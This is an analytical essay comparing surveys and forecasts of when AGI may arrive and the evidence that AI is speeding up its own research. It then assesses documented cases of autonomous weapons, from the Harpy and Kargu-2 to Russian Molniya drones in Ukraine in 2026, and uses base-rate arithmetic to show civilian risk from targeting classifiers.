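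Some researchers do think this. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October 2026, a month after Astra's release. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. But 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which adds up to 66%. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. The two surveys differ too much in sample and wording for the fall from 76% to 52.4% to show that researchers changed their minds.

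The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which makes the low response rate a little less worrying.

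The main question in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts did not publish the new results until September 2026.

The third, more recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. It asked whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year.

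The institute's definition requires a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that a system met this definition, and a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

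### How wording and conditions move the dates

AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. The gap is strange, because machines that could do that could also take over every occupation. The researchers don't know why the dates differ so much, though they think definitions and wording contribute. Perhaps people thought of ability when they read "task", but of law, trust and habit when they read "occupation".

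The form of the question also affects the dates that surveys produce. AI Impacts gives half the respondents a year and asks for a probability, and gives the other half a probability and asks for a year. For an earlier round of the survey, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations and reporting a range, which is more accurate than a single year. The range for that round runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

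The panel's 2050 comes with the condition that AGI arrives this century at all. Without the condition, the median expert's chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

$$0.80\times0.50=0.40$$

By the same reasoning, the chance is 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065. The calculation is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | 50% date |
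|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, assuming it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same, without the assumption (own calculation) | about 2057 |

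A stricter definition doesn't always bring a later date. AI Impacts included physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out, and asked its question more than a year earlier, yet its respondents gave a date eight years sooner. The choice of respondents probably has a large effect too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds for a date between 2040 and 2050. Three years later, AI Impacts' first respondents gave 2061, even though AI had advanced quickly in the meantime.

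### How far the answers lag behind the models

The researchers who gave the 2042 date answered the survey two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of one hour on METR's software tasks. By the time AI Impacts published their answers, the best measured horizon was at least 16 hours. Nobody knows what date the same researchers would give now, but it would probably be earlier, because the 50% date had moved 19 years closer in the eight years to 2024.

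A model nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. The institute had asked for the longest horizon that any model would reach by then at an 80% success rate. The best value at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The same experts saw a 50% chance of AI reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, while the superforecasters put the 50% date at 2028. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours requires fewer than one and a half doublings. That would take less than ten months even at seven months a doubling, the rate METR first reported for 50% horizons. The experts may have expected progress to slow, but it would have to slow sharply for the eight-hour horizon to take until 2030.

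### The UK AI Security Institute's list of limitations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked directly what researchers think AI still lacks, since surveys that ask for dates reveal little about this. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, combines interviews, a literature review and a workshop to describe the state of AI in September 2025. It identifies eight limitations that keep AI from automating most cognitive labour. UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* discusses them under six headings, which the table compares with results from 2026.

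| Limitation | The position in 2025 | Has it eased? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose results are hard to check | Good at mathematics and code, behind elsewhere | Little. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People ahead on anything over a few hours | Much, in software. Horizon of at least 16 hours |
| Messy environments | Claude's office shop lost money | Partly. Losses became rare, but people still talked the AI into bad deals |
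| Reliability | Confident errors, which add up over long tasks | Partly. The best 80% horizon doubled in spring 2026 |
| Adaptability | No natural way to keep learning on the job | Within a session only. Astra learned new games, but its weights did not change |
| Original insight | Papers that recycled ideas or pursued dull ones | In mathematics, if recent proofs hold. Reviewers rejected both AI research papers in a 2026 trial |

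The Institute mostly interviewed people who think more scaling will be enough for AGI, and it warns that the report does not represent the full range of expert opinion. The list is more persuasive in one respect, because even people optimistic about current methods named these shortcomings. But critics of those methods might have added others, such as the lack of the world models that LeCun considers essential. Even within the group, some thought AGI impossible without continual learning.

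The Institute's only projection with a date already looks slow. The Institute assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven months, and projected month-long tasks by 2030. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the same doubling time gives about 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in early 2028.

AI's capacity for original insight has changed most since the interviews, when most of the experts called its absence a major shortcoming. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a strong counterexample to that view. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A computer can check either version, but mathematicians have a much better chance of finding the new idea in the short one. The Institute had suggested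 watching for more ordinary signs, such as leading journals accepting papers by AI, which would be better evidence about research in general.

### Short forecasts and long ones

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known short-timeline forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the forecast has AI agents improving gradually in 2025 and 2026, then becoming good enough at programming to speed up AI research. It has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

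The group has since changed its dates twice. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reports that the group moved its forecasts later, to the early 2030s for fully autonomous programming and about 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the group's own timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. The group had presented 2027 as the most likely year, with later years also possible. In November 2026 it published an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

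The companies' dates are close to these. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Hassabis's date for AGI is 2028 or 2029.

Scott Alexander helped with *AI 2027*, but his own forecast is less confident. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In support of the early dates, he argues that AI already knows enough for most of these jobs and that its ability to stay on a long task is improving exponentially. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of computing power from about 2028, a lack of training examples from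 the most skilled people, and the possibility that notes can't replace real memory. He also expects a delay between ability and use, with an even chance that AI will take under ten years to go from being able to do 90% of these jobs to actually doing half of them.

Much of the case for long timelines rests on the same missing abilities. tportal quotes Malcolm Murray, a writer of the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had lengthened their timelines in the previous year because they had seen how uneven AI's performance was. He added that AI would need far more practical skill to cope with the complexity of the real world, and that society changes slowly. A decade or two is a reasonable guess if each remaining gap takes a separate invention, but it could be far too long if AI soon does most of the inventing.

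### Does AI speed up its own development?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. This doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up, because new ideas usually get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much as the last, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down. Alexander thinks nobody knows which case is closer to reality when AI researchers are plentiful and the chips for their experiments are scarce.

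There is good evidence that AI now does a lot of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only

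$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx1.35$$

A newer estimate is higher. In November METR published an investigation for which Anthropic gave it unusually deep access, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the conclusions. METR estimated that AI's abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. The 26% share could not explain a doubling by itself, so Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

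Outsiders can check only part of this. From public models alone, one can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part sceptics would most want to read. The lower end of METR's interval is also well below a doubling.

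Other evidence supports the same conclusion but also has weaknesses. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that Anthropic's researchers said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, an estimate it considers probably too high. In an Anthropic comparison, Mythos made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place in companies that know their own workflows well. It also notes that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

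Naam presents the case against a rapid take-off. In OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, the length of task its agents completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's chart had implied. Google's internal data also showed much shorter task lengths than the forecasts. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR's report could both be right if the companies differ, or if AI speeds up parts of the research that task success rates don't measure.

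In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observed that people still set research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents behind the two rejected papers did all the engineering but gave up on good ideas too early, which suggests why this human role matters. The evidence now favours a real speed-up, at least at Anthropic. Whether it continues depends largely on how soon AI gets better at choosing what to try.

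### The record of past forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would reach specific achievements. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel answered a different question, but their forecasts imply a chance of more than 40% by that year.

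In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if the proof stands, this happened about a year after the paper was published. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is also below METR's estimate. One unlikely event proves little about a forecaster, but these errors all underestimate AI progress.

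Other forecasts have been too early. According to Fortune (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AGI could come "as early as 2026". On most definitions it has not, though he was naming an early possibility. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* erred in both directions. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years before he expected, but the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got nearly everything else right up to early 2025, but Alexander is a colleague and was introducing their joint project. Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI's test results more than its effects on society, though there are too few cases to be sure.

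Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also follow the latest news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters and finds that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, everyone who changed their date except Benjamin Todd moved it later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier again. If forecasters used all the information they had, nobody could predict the direction of their next change. These swings suggest that forecasters react too strongly to the newest models, so the AI Futures Project's return to 2027 deserves some caution.

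Forecasters' interests and the way they were selected affect all of these sources. Fortune notes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy. University researchers make up most of AAAI's sample, and many of them work on methods that compete with scaling. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because it draws names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

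Working at an AI company can have a large effect on a person's expectations of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Part of the difference is probably due to knowledge, because the staff see unreleased models and use AI for programming, which it does best. They also chose to join a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and many of them will be richer if it arrives.

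## Weapons already in use and the general intelligence they need

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, but autonomous weapons can be built without it. Researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* on 28 July 2015, at the opening of a major AI conference. The letter described such weapons as feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit preset criteria and kills them. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for those. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", which means that people should exercise real judgement over each use of force and not merely give formal approval. More than 34,000 people have signed it.

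### Walsh's argument and his critics

Toby Walsh, who helped to organise the letter, thinks the danger comes from giving autonomy to simple machines. He told a conference in Canberra, according to CIO magazine, that a very intelligent program can be harmless if nothing depends on its output, while a "dumb" drone with the power to decide who dies is a serious threat. He thought that making an armed drone work without a human operator was mostly an engineering problem.

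The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter misguided and reckless. Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, listed his objections: no robot can really kill without human intervention, the weapons in question already exist, the real worry is sentient robots, and UN bans hardly work. The first two objections seem to conflict, though Galliott may have meant that a person always builds the machine and switches it on. Walsh answered with the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea. He wrote that its automatic mode can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands, but he cited no case of it doing so.

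In 2018, Major Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army officer at the think tank Chatham House, made a more careful case against alarm. Her World Economic Forum article *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* criticised "over-hyped, catastrophic visions of the imminent dangers" but accepted that the legal and ethical questions behind them were real. She thought that critics were lumping together several ways of losing control, including misuses of simple automation such as a machine gun triggered by a heat sensor. The law of war also requires an attacker to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. McKendrick argued that machines cannot make this judgement because they lack moral agency, so existing law already forbids handing the decision to them. She added that doing so would also defy common sense, because no commander should want a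 weapon whose effects are unpredictable. British policy then defined autonomy by the ability to understand a commander's intentions, and a machine that could do this might never exist.

McKendrick and Walsh were partly talking about different machines. McKendrick doubted that anyone would build a substitute for a commander, while Walsh feared a crude device that nobody supervises. McKendrick's legal argument may well be right, but it is about what careful armies should do, and a weapon can work even if it is unlawful.

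### The functions in an attack

An attack involves several functions, and they make very different demands on a machine.

| Function | What narrow software can do | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Follow a route or compare the ground with stored pictures | Realising that the mission no longer makes sense |
| Detect | Register a radar signal, heat or movement | Very little |
| Classify | Match an object to a type, such as "lorry" | Telling a lorry full of ammunition from one full of bread |
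| Choose | Take the first object that fits | Weighing military value against harm to civilians |
| Strike | Steer to the chosen point | Very little |
| Assess | Check whether a vehicle still moves or a radar still transmits | Seeing that a wounded soldier is out of the fight |
| Stop | Obey a time limit, a boundary or a recall signal | Recognising surrender, or noticing that children have arrived |

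Narrow software can perform some version of every function, so a weapon can go through the whole sequence without general intelligence. In a 2021 statement reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the weapon carries a "target profile", a rough description of a type of target, and strikes when its sensors find something that fits. The user doesn't choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

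People can still make some of the difficult judgements in advance. If a commander sends a weapon over an empty desert for an hour and it attacks only radars, hardly any civilians are at risk, so the weapon doesn't need to recognise them. The ICRC said in 2021 that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons in roughly this way, against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Driverless taxis also depend on a restricted setting, but they don't face an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

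Software can learn to recognise surrender when a soldier raises both hands in front of a fixed gun, but this narrow ability leaves out many other cases. A soldier may instead wave a shirt, lie still with a broken arm or walk towards the enemy unarmed, and in some of these cases he may be pretending. To interpret what he is doing, an observer has to consider what happened a minute earlier and what the soldier could hope to gain.

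Some defenders of autonomy argue that a robot need not be free of error and should be judged against the soldiers who would otherwise decide, whose conduct is often poor. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, reported this argument in 2013. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep them within the law. Walsh, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, his 2023 submission to a House of Lords inquiry, agrees that software could reduce accidental deaths, but proposes that a person choose the target and fire. The weapon could act on its own only to break off the attack if the target turned out not to be legitimate, so a software error could waste a weapon but could not choose whom to attack.

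### The Harpy

The clearest example of an autonomous weapon, the Harpy, is older than modern AI. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. According to a Verge article reprinted by Rešlová, soldiers launch it from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. When it detects an air-defence radar's signal, it dives onto the radar. The long flight time matters because crews often switch their radars off to hide their position.

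People choose the area, and the Harpy selects the particular radar without further human input. It fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, and its maker calls it one. Others prefer the term loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. A broad definition of autonomous weapons includes even landmines, and Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the line between automated and autonomous has moved over the decades.

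The Harpy needs little intelligence because it finds its targets by their radar signals. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, points out in the same article that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a powerful radar. A weapon that uses a camera to find people or vehicles has a much harder classification problem, and a mistake may kill a child. Modern machine learning made that kind of weapon practical, and the later cases all involve it.

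### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In mid-2021 several news outlets suggested that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time. Their source was a few sentences about the 2020 fighting around Tripoli in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down the commander Khalifa Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

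The report establishes less than the headlines implied. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The sentence about programming describes how the weapons were set up but doesn't identify a strike that took place without a link to an operator. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) notes that the panel did not say whether anyone had died. The Verge quoted the panel's phrase "significant casualties" as if it referred to Haftar's troops, but in the report it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems. The date is also uncertain. Press accounts usually give March 2020, when the offensive began, but the panel's list of arms transfers dates its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May.

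The manufacturer, STM, advertised on-board machine learning that could deal with fixed or moving targets, including people. After the report came out, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had reasons to exaggerate the drone's abilities in the brochure and to understate them afterwards. Kallenborn thought the panel heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. McDonald thought that a Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody outside knew whether these had. He also noted that long-range artillery was used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

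The same list of transfers includes a Harpy, identified in April 2020. It is better evidence than the Kargu-2 that a weapon able to select its own targets had reached the Libyan war, though the entry records a transfer, not an attack.

### The Lancet and target lock in Ukraine

There is far more footage of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA, part of the Kalashnikov group, than of the Kargu-2, but it is similarly unclear whether the Lancet has chosen its own targets. ZALA has advertised it as able to find and hit targets by itself. Videos from Ukraine typically show the view from its camera, and from 2023 some showed software locking on to a vehicle. Viewers can't tell from the lock symbol whether a person or the software picked that vehicle, and the Russian side decides which videos to publish.

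Ukrainian drones commonly have a similar function called target lock. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how a person finds and marks a target in the video feed, and the software then tracks it. If Russian jamming cuts the link in the last seconds, the drone continues to the target. This isn't an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because a person selected the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that all the systems then deployed still involved people to a significant degree.

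Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. A drone that needs an operator until the last moment is useless if the enemy can break the connection earlier. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), a Ukrainian specialist says it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons and expects operators to stay for the medium term. He also describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. Such a drone is already an autonomous weapon if it then strikes without the operator's approval. He evidently uses "fully autonomous" to mean a machine that runs the entire mission, so his caution is compatible with Walsh's alarm.

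Ukraine may have crossed this line some time ago. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He also said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. His account fits Zhluktenko's if these strikes were trials and not routine operations. The quadcopters used in 2024 would closely match the one in the 2015 letter. But the claim about the 2024 strikes rests on the word of a politician with an interest in showing how advanced Ukraine's weapons are.

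### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, came down near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises the New York Times investigation. Russian operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, but onboard software was to select the exact point of impact. Its developers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

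Several pieces of evidence support this account. Ukrainian air-defence officials said the drones in the group gave off no radio traffic, and the wreckage had no antennas for remote control. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would not be enough by itself, because a drone could also fly a preset route to preset coordinates. The stronger evidence was the computer inside, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which is a small commercial device. Its contents were not encrypted, so investigators could read the stored pictures of the terrain and the code listing the types of object the drone was to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the devices in the newspaper's photographs were its own.

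Apart from Nvidia's confirmation, most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and specialists, whose country is at war with the drone's owner. The code shows what the drone could do, but the claim that it was aiming at a propane tank is an inference. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She has also said that the Russian technology isn't autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) goes further in its headline than Bondar does, and if Fedorov is right, Ukraine's quadcopters came earlier.

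The machine also had little to decide, because people picked the petrol station and the software only had to pick something within it. This is still a choice of target in the ICRC's sense, since nobody specified the object or the moment, but the area was tiny compared with the one a Harpy can search. The three victims were killed by a failure in navigation, which is among the functions that need the least judgement, and not by a wrong choice of target. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit the wall and exploded above people who were sheltering there.

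Use seems to have grown quickly since. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on military technology, said in July that both sides were in the early stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. By October he was reporting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Both statements come from one official, who has said he wants to draw attention to the threat. Counting drones in the air also doesn't show how each one found its target.

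### Autonomous navigation over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones, nearly all of them at Kyiv, and killed eight people, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). Beskrestnov said Ukraine's jamming had defeated satellite and radio guidance, so Russia was now using an autonomous guidance system and hitting the city essentially "at random".

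The known technology here differs from that in Zaporizhzhia, although this sounds like the same thing on a larger scale. Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* describes Susanin, a system that compares pictures from the drone's camera with stored images of the ground and corrects the route to a preset point. It works less well in bad weather or when the terrain has changed. A drone guided this way steers itself to a place that a person chose, much like the cruise missiles that the 2015 letter excluded. American Tomahawk missiles already matched images of the ground in the 1980s, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN point out in a November 2026 study of Russian weapons.

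Molfar and AIN cite Ukrainian intelligence reports of new Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays an analyst's claim that Russia used the daytime attacks on Kyiv to calibrate such systems and used civilians' videos to see what it had hit. Calibration would explain why the drones came by day, when they are easier to shoot down, but so would an attempt to frighten the population. Nothing made public so far shows that a drone over Kyiv chose its own target.

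### Why outsiders can seldom verify autonomous use

| Weapon | Ability to select targets | Evidence that it did so in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Established, for radars | The UN panel recorded a transfer to Libya, not an attack |
| Kargu-2 | Advertised, later denied | An ambiguous passage in the UN panel's report |
| Lancet | Advertised | Videos that don't show who chose the target |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Claimed by a former minister | His statement |
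| Molniya, July 2026 | Supported by code from recovered computers | Strong but indirect, and mostly from one side |
| Jet-powered drones, December 2026 | Reported for some new designs | None public, only evidence of autonomous navigation |

It is easier to establish that a weapon can operate autonomously than that it has done so, because the same weapon can often be controlled manually too. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control, because the difference lies in the programming. The explosion usually destroys the drone's computer, and the army that launched it keeps any record of what the operator did.

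Armies and manufacturers also have reasons to mislead others about a weapon's autonomy. A company may exaggerate it to attract buyers, a government may deny it to avoid blame for unlawful deaths, and the victim's government may exaggerate it to obtain help. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were fortunate that the Russians had left the module unencrypted. Encrypting such modules would be simple, so future cases could easily be harder to prove, even if there are more of them.

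Even a readable module gives only part of the answer. To prove autonomous use, an investigator would need a flight log showing what the software detected, what it chose and whether anyone could have intervened. The lack of such logs is a poor reason to assume that autonomous attacks are rare or that every drone without an antenna attacked autonomously.

### The timing of the danger, and what machines still can't do

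The 2015 letter was right about timing, even on a cautious reading of the evidence. When it appeared, a weapon that selected its own radar targets had existed for about three decades. Camera-guided weapons that could plausibly select their own targets were on sale within about five years, and by 2026 there was good evidence that one had killed people. Dubow points out that Russia managed this although it lags in AI. The onboard computer sells for a few hundred dollars, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. The danger these weapons already pose does not depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives.

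Other military uses do depend on abilities that machines lack or have not shown reliably. One example is attacking individual people in a town while sparing those the law protects. The software would have to tell a fighter from an armed shopkeeper and recognize when a fighter has surrendered. A frontier model can interpret a photograph far better than a small recognition program, but it is too large to run on a small drone, and a drone that has lost its link can't connect to one running elsewhere. Speed is another obstacle because a diving drone, unlike the simulated robot that Astra steered, can't pause while a model reasons.

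Long missions without supervision are also difficult. The specialist quoted by UNN worries that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone against friendly forces or civilians. A human pilot who is lost usually knows it and can turn back. A weapon that searches for days would have to deal with an enemy who adapts. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. A soldier who saw through the trick once would remember it, but a drone with fixed software will keep making the same mistake until its developers retrain it.

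Planning and running a whole operation, as in Gubrud's original definition of AGI, requires even more abilities, including the judgement about harm and advantage that McKendrick thought no machine could make. A force that intends to obey the law has to wait until machines have most of these abilities or keep people in charge of the decisions that need them. Walsh warned the House of Lords that terrorists and rogue states would probably not wait, since a weapon that often kills the wrong people may still serve their purposes.

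## How AI's missing abilities affect the harm autonomous weapons could do

The abilities AI lacks could cause some harms from autonomous weapons and prevent others, so better AI could make the weapons safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. A drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer may kill the farmer. But a government whose machines can't patrol a city on their own still needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours.

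### A classifier in a town

In an invented example, a drone searches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are combatants and the rest are civilians. Its software correctly flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. Even with this accuracy, it flags 95 combatants and 99 civilians, because civilians far outnumber combatants. If the drone fires at everyone it flags, it will attack more civilians than combatants.

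If a share $c$ of the people are combatants, and the software flags a share $d$ of them and a share $f$ of everyone else, the share of flagged people who are combatants is

$$\frac{cd}{cd+(1-c)f}=\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.01}\approx49\%$$

| Combatants among 10,000 people | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Combatants as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
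| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

The software is the same in every row, so a detection rate measured on a test range is a poor guide to how many civilians the weapon would kill in a particular place. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, a twentieth of what it was, for 95% of the people flagged in the original town to be combatants.

Longer searches increase the danger to civilians. If the drone scanned the town every day for 30 days and its errors were independent, it would flag about 26% of the civilians, or roughly 2,600 people, at least once. Real errors would probably repeat, because software that mistakes a walking stick for a rifle will do so again the next day. That would put a smaller group of people in danger every day.

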